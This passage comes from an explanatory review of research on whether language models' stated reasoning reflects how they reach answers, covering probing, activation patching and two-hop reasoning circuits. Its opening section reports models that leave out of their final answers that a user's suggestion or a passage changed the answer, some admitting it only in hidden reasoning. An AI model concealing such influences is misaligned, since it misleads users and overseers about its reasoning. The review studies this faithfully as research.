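| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven frontier models tested. The output of most of the others hardly ever mentioned that a suggestion had changed the answer.

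Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own responses, after replacing only the last line of each with a correct one based on the removal test. The training examples included users' suggestions, passages, search results and other models' answers. They also trained a version that acknowledged the influence in its reasoning instead. On a smaller test set, this version scored 0.74 when judged by its reasoning and 0.50 when judged by its last line. So a model can write in its reasoning that a suggestion affected it but leave this out of the answer the user reads.

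The result closest to reading comprehension comes from science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on these from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. The untrained model often credited the passage when the passage had made no difference. Training only on users' suggestions left the model worse on passages than it was before training.

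Some of these false attributions may be accurate, because the removal test has the same weakness as the deletion tests on multi-step questions. If a model took a date from the passage but could have given it without the passage, "I relied on the passage" would be true, but the test would count it as an error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. But confusion about the instructions doesn't explain all the errors. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to name only information that would have changed its answer, its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51 on the smaller test set.

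A line naming "the passage" is also too vague to test whether a model took an expected step. It would be equally true of a model that compared only the last digits of the two years and one that compared them properly.

### Probing for coreference

Looking inside the model avoids relying on the reasoning it writes. One method is a probe, a small classifier that tries to extract a particular fact from the network's internal vectors. To test for coreference, the probe receives only the vectors for two expressions, such as "he" and "Leo Strauss", and predicts whether the expressions refer to the same thing. Since the probe doesn't receive the rest of the text, success suggests the vectors already contain this information.

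In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) asked whether BERT's vectors contain more linguistic information after it learns to answer questions. They also trained some models on random answers, which should make BERT worse at reading.

| BERT's training after pretraining | F1 on questions | Coreference probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2 |
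| SQuAD | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| SQuAD with random answers | 7.4 | 78.9 |
| HotpotQA with random answers | 12.5 | 79.5 |

The probe's score hardly changed, even when the model became far worse at answering questions. The same thing happened with Quoref, whose questions are supposed to require coreference. The model's F1 was 69.5 when the researchers trained the whole network and 10.2 when they trained only the layer that picks the answer. The probe scored 83.1 in the first case and 81.7 in the second.

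One possible explanation was that Quoref doesn't really require coreference, since the fully trained model could still answer about 55% of the questions after the researchers replaced every pronoun in the passage with random characters. But when they removed these questions and others with an obvious shortcut, the fully trained model was still far ahead, with an F1 of 38.4 against 6.8.

The main fault turned out to be in the probe's own data. In 78.3% of the pairs, the two expressions refer to different things, so a probe that always answers "different" scores almost as well as one that uses BERT's vectors. In the best case, after training on Quoref, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on the pairs that refer to the same thing and fell by 1.2 points on the rest. Because the first group is so small, the overall gain was only

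$$0.217 \times 13.3 - 0.783 \times 1.2 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein conclude that training did improve BERT's ability to resolve coreference and that the standard test had concealed the improvement. This is plausible, but a probe that had only become more likely to answer "same" would also gain on one group and lose on the other, so a tool meant to detect whether models use shortcuts could do well by using one itself.

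### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a perfect probe would not settle whether the model takes the expected reasoning steps. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that probing reveals what information is present but not necessarily what the model uses. For example, BERT's vectors might identify "he" as Leo Strauss while BERT answers by picking the location nearest to "born".

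Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its internal state by changing that state. Suppose a passage gives the birthplaces of two people and says that one of them, Leo Strauss, wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The model is asked where the book's author was born. Researchers first run the model on a version of the passage that names the other person as the author, and save the internal state at the author's name. They then run the model on the original passage, but substitute the saved state at the same point. If the answer changes to the other person's birthplace, it must have depended on the information about the author in that state.

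In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) gave language models passages with altered facts, such as one that puts Seattle's Space Needle in New York. They replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with activity from a run on an unrelated passage and question, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Replacing about ten attention heads was enough to make an answer very unlikely when the model had drawn it from the passage, while an answer from memory required replacing more than 30, mostly different ones.

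One of the heads used for reading the passage attended mainly to the answer, so Basu and colleagues used it to show where answers came from, much as MechLight does. But such heads also attended strongly to the passage's answer when the model ignored it and answered from memory. The model had located "New York" without using it, so anyone who looked only at the attention weights would have wrongly concluded that the model's answer came from the passage.

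*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a state copied in by patching may not fit the rest of the run, and that other parts of the network may do the same job. The answer could therefore change because the patch disrupted the model, or stay the same even though the model normally uses that state. The first problem is less serious if researchers predict a particular new answer in advance, since a disrupted model is unlikely to give that answer by chance.

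### Patching the steps a model wrote

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used this kind of prediction to test written reasoning. The prompts contain facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about things with invented names, so a model can't answer from memory. Each question takes two to six lookups, and the model has to write down the result of each.

For every step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step gave a different result, and ran the model again. They copied the internal state from the place where the model wrote the new result into the original run. The original prompt contained the facts needed to continue from the new result, so they knew which final answer to expect. They also tried simply editing the written result. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the expected one in these proportions:

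| What the researchers changed | Expected new answer |
|---|---|
| The written result of a step | 88.2% |
| The internal state where the model wrote it | 76.9% |
| The internal state at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The internal state at a random place | 11.3% |

Most of the written steps therefore did affect the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its steps, because editing changed the answer more often than patching did. At least some of that gap probably arises because patching is a weaker change. It replaces the state at layer 8 of 36, and the model can still use the original word from the layers below. Even patching the fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit for this method, worked less often than editing the text.

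The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as questions required more lookups. Patching gave the expected answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers could use only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs because each run needed a correct answer in exactly the right format.

This is the most direct evidence that written steps can be the ones that produce the answer, but the task was favourable. The model had to write out every step, and the invented names left it few other ways to answer. An ordinary passage about a well-known film gives a model more ways to answer without following the steps.

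### A network small enough to take apart

Researchers can also work out the whole procedure if the network is simple enough. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first gave Llama 2 7B prompts that state two facts, such as that A is a species in the genus B and that B belongs to the family C, and then ask for A's family. The model did well. When they added another species with its own genus and family, the probability of the right answer fell by about half, as if the model were choosing between the two families at random.

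To find out why, they trained a network with just three layers and one attention head per layer. Every input had five such chains, made of arbitrary symbols, followed by the starting symbol of one chain. The network went through two stages.

For the first 400 or so training steps, the model learned to guess among the five endings. It collected every symbol that came second in a pair (the B's and the C's) and cancelled out those that also came first in a pair, which left only the C's. This shortcut is much like answering a "where" question with any location in the passage.

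After about 800 steps, the network abruptly began to answer almost every question correctly, using a different procedure:

- In the first layer, the second symbol in each pair stores a copy of the first, so B stores A and C stores B.
- In the second layer, the question's symbol, A, finds the symbol that stores A, which is B.
- In the third layer, it uses B in the same way to find C.

This closely matches the expected steps for a bridge question.

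Guo and colleagues tested this account with a much simpler model that has only three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, one for each layer's part of the procedure. The strengths of the three parts are

$$w_1 = s(\alpha), \qquad w_2 = s(\beta w_1), \qquad w_3 = s(\gamma w_1 w_2),$$

where $s(u) = e^u / (e^u + M)$ and $M$ grows with the number of competing tokens. The last strength, $w_3$, determines how strongly the model favours the right answer. While $w_1$ and $w_2$ are small, raising $\gamma$ makes almost no difference, so the three parts have to develop together. In training, the simple model made no progress for about 1,000 steps and then improved suddenly. It had no early guessing stage, because Guo and colleagues had left that procedure out.

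This shows that the three-part procedure can produce a sudden improvement like the one in the network. It is weaker evidence that the procedure caused the network's improvement, because the researchers built the simple model to follow that procedure. A more direct test would have been to patch the state that should contain B and check whether the answer changed to the end of another chain.

The evidence from larger models comes from their answers. Guo and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would teach Llama 2 the second procedure and that it would then handle any number of extra chains. After they trained it on 1,000 prompts with one extra chain each, it answered correctly with high probability even with four. This fits their prediction, but other procedures that follow the right chain would presumably produce the same result. Newer models also need less help. The three current models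 that Tao and colleagues tested answered most of their rebuilt questions correctly, although each question included complete paths to wrong answers.

### Does the first step come first?

In the three-layer network, the intermediate item appears one layer before the answer. Many researchers have expected large models to work through their steps in the same order. Most research on this uses questions that models answer from memory, so it is less relevant to reading a passage.

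*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), an early example, tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In about 70% of cases, mentioning the relevant song instead of another made the singer's name, here Stevie Wonder, easier to find in the model's internal state. Artificially strengthening this signal made the model's answer more consistent with what it knew about the singer's mother in only about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence that the models identified the singer was therefore stronger than the evidence that they used this information to answer.

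In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the search to questions with up to four steps. They copied the internal state from each layer into a second prompt, had the model describe what the state contained, and recorded the first layer from which it could name each person, place or thing. The table gives the average of these layers for questions the models answered correctly.

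| | First intermediate item, at the question's subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two steps | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three steps | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four steps | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, two steps | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B, three steps | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B, four steps | 5.4 | 9.5 |

For four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer appeared before the first intermediate item, which a strict step-by-step procedure shouldn't allow. Liu and colleagues propose that the model retrieves many related facts early, including possible answers, and that later layers select the relevant one. But the answer comes before the first intermediate item in only one of the six rows of averages. GPT-J had just 42 correct four-step questions, so its averages for those questions are not very reliable either.

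An answer that appears early may also be little more than a guess. If a question asks for the official language of some country, "English" is a likely candidate before the model has worked out which country it is. Liu and colleagues tested whether the early states mattered by replacing them with states from a run where the question's subject was scrambled. In GPT-J, replacing early states near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject, but in Llama 3 it had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. So Llama 3, which showed the clearest reversal of the expected order, seems to have depended less on the early states where its answer appeared.

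### Choosing which steps to look for

Unlike word scores, patching can test whether an answer depends on an intermediate result at a particular point in the computation. The result doesn't need its own word in the passage, and the researcher can predict what the answer will change to instead of just measuring how much the original answer weakens. But the researcher still has to decide which result to look for and where.

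Even for a simple task, it can be hard to guess how a network solves it. Guo and colleagues' three-layer network learned to follow the chain one link at a time, whereas earlier theoretical work had proposed that networks solve such problems by a different procedure, which needs fewer layers when the chains are long. Guo and colleagues could discover this because their network was small enough to examine completely, which is not practical for a large language model.

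For the question about the two films, a researcher might replace the state at "1932" with one from a passage that gives the date as 2010. A model that compares whole years should switch its answer to *Blind Shaft*. One that compares only the last digits should still choose *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, because 0 is lower than 3, but so would a model that relied on "pre-Code". To tell these last two apart, the researcher would have to suspect that "pre-Code" mattered and change the state there as well.
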